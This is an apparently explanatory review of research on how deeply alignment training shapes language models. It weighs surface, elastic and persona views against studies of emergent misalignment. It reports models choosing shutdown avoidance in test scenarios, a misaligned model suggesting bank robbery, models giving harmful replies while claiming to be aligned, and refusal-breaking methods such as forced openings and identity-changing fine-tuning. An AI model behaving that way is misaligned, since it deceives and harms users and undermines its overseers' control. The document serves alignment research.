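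If pre-training shapes models this strongly, developers could begin alignment at that stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, adding synthetic documents about AI systems to the training data for some of them. They then gave each model scenarios with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text described AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

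The effect lasted through fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time if they had seen the good examples and 34% if they had not. This supports the elastic view's claim that some effects of pre-training persist after ordinary post-training.

Other results from the same study fit badly with the view that the volume of data determines the pull. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training used about a tenth as many synthetic documents as adding them throughout, yet worked almost as well, with misalignment rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. Models trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI systems ended up better aligned after post-training than the ordinary ones. The timing and content of the data evidently matter too.

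### Choosing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author who can write many characters. In their account, a model learns these characters, or personas, from the people, fictional figures and AI systems in its pre-training text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply, so the effects of training can spread to situations the examples don't cover.

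Interconnects' *Character training* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude 3 was its first model to receive "character training". RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes this as training traits, values and manner into the weights, which gives a more stable result than prompting for them.

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from the loss of refusals, because the model behaves differently across many subjects rather than only complying more with harmful requests.

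*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course. This suggests that the implied intent matters, since a teacher who supplies flawed code for a lesson is a different character from a programmer who slips it into a customer's software.

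*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. One model that had learned to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers looked for what had changed inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature was more active in every misaligned model, and in pre-training text it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

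Later experiments found similar features in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of directions present before fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and that adding those directions to an untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

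The character view predicts that adversarial steering works best when the input changes how the model represents the Assistant's character. It also explains why forced openings work. Once a reply has begun to comply, the model continues as a character who complies. Meaningless strings that defeat refusals fit the view less well because they contain no information about a character. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings exploit faults in how the model portrays the Assistant.

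The main challenge comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For each test prompt, they measured how far its activations in the original model were from the average activations for the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model misbehaved less on prompts that were farther away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this correlation from averages over small groups of prompts at the best-performing layer, so it is probably weaker for single prompts.

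Models that were told to be evil showed no such pattern on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning just replaces the model's character with an evil one. In one of the four models, though, the correlation was about −0.65 whether the model was fine-tuned or told to be evil. Li and colleagues also found that directions linked to misalignment did not always carry over between datasets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. This result is hard to explain if a single persona direction causes every case of misalignment.

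Other results suggest that emergent misalignment is less coherent than a single villainous persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some models produced harmful replies while describing themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

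A weaker version of the character view survives these objections. A model could express a trait most strongly in situations like those where it learned the trait, just as people behave differently in different settings. But this version predicts less, because someone would have to know both the model's character and its training data to say where the misbehaviour will appear.

### Depth or a switch

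When narrow training changes behaviour in many unrelated areas, it must have altered something that those behaviours share. Such a change is deep in the sense that it is general, but it can still be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that was misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

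Earlier safety training did not consistently protect models from becoming misaligned during later training. After fine-tuning on bad advice, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. With reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, however, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it. Tice and colleagues found that even good examples in pre-training did not prevent emergent misalignment.

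Repairs to misaligned models may be less complete than they seem, even though fine-tuning appears to induce and remove misalignment easily. A model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the original training data.

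Other evidence suggests that safety training can reach beyond the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document about making a biological weapon, without any chat formatting, and it changed the subject every time. In another test, the model had to continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide its next task. It gave a probability of 88% to the outcome leading to a harmless task and 1% to the one leading to a harmful task. Over many versions of this test, the pre-trained model usually put the chance near 50%. Safety training had therefore changed more than the style of replies, since it affected predictions in a role it was not directly meant to shape. None of these tests measured how much retraining would undo these effects.

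### Where the views conflict

Both the surface and character views hold that post-training mostly draws on what the model learned in pre-training, and a persona can count as one of the styles that alignment selects from. The views differ on how far the effects of post-training spread. If alignment were only a matter of format, training on insecure code should change how a model writes code and little else, so emergent misalignment is strong evidence against the narrowest surface view.

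Their shared premise is uncertain. Marks and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes during post-training, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect much larger post-training runs to allow more behaviour that doesn't come from any persona, although they did not find their model less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

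The elastic and character views differ on which way further training moves a model. On the elastic view, it should generally move the model towards its pre-trained behaviour. On the character view, the direction depends on what the new data imply about the Assistant, so good data should strengthen alignment and bad data can make a model worse than it was before alignment. Elasticity can explain the quick repair of GPT-4o, even though the repair seems to favour the character view. The 6,000 bad examples were a much smaller dataset than OpenAI's original post-training data, so further training should have undone their effect first.

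Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different meanings of "depth". In the surface view, depth means how much new computation alignment adds. In the elastic view, it means how long alignment lasts, and in the character view, how widely it applies. All three groups could therefore cite the same model as support.

### A model that changes after brief retraining

Chen and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which initially gave no harmful replies to their direct requests. After they fine-tuned it on a small dataset that changed the assistant's identity but contained no harmful answers, the rate of harmful replies rose to 96%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 46.5% to 46.6%. They then attached a simple linear correction extracted from the original chat model, and the rate of harmful replies fell to 8%.

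According to the surface view, retraining removed a thin layer of behaviour without changing the model's knowledge, and the easy repair restored that layer. The repair supports this view less than it seems to. A similar correction also stopped harmful replies in the pre-trained model, which had no lost alignment to restore, so the repair shows that refusal is easy to add, regardless of what the retraining removed.

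The elastic account, in which the model reverted towards pre-training, doesn't alone explain why the retrained model gave harmful replies to 96% of these requests, since the pre-trained model had done so for only 66%. Part of the difference may come from the chat model's greater skill at following instructions, which retraining did not remove.

The character view most directly explains how fine-tuning could weaken refusals even though the data contained no harmful examples. On this view, the model learned that the Assistant was now a different sort of character, one that agreed to things the old one would have refused. If that is right, other traits should have changed too, and presenting the same data as lines in a play should have weakened the effect. Chen and colleagues did not test either prediction.

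A better test of the surface view would be to take a current model that resists disguised requests and try to reproduce its safety by adding a final-layer correction to its pre-trained version. If the corrected model refused plain requests but remained vulnerable to disguised ones, post-training must have built some of that resistance deeper in the network.

A good test of elasticity would be further training on neutral text that resembles neither the pre-training data nor unsafe replies. It would count against the view if the model's answers to harmful requests moved no closer to the pre-trained model's, or if larger models kept their alignment longer than smaller ones. Qi and colleagues found that the same harmless tasks eroded refusal in Llama 2 but hardly at all in Gemma, which suggests that a general pull towards pre-training can't predict the damage by itself.

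Marks and colleagues say that it would count against the character view if a model behaved unlike any real person, fictional character or other persona in its training text. They attribute the odd mistakes that models make today, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to limited ability. Clearer evidence against the view would be a model that misbehaved just as broadly when its training data gave an innocent reason for the bad examples, because the view explains broad misbehaviour by what those examples imply about the Assistant.
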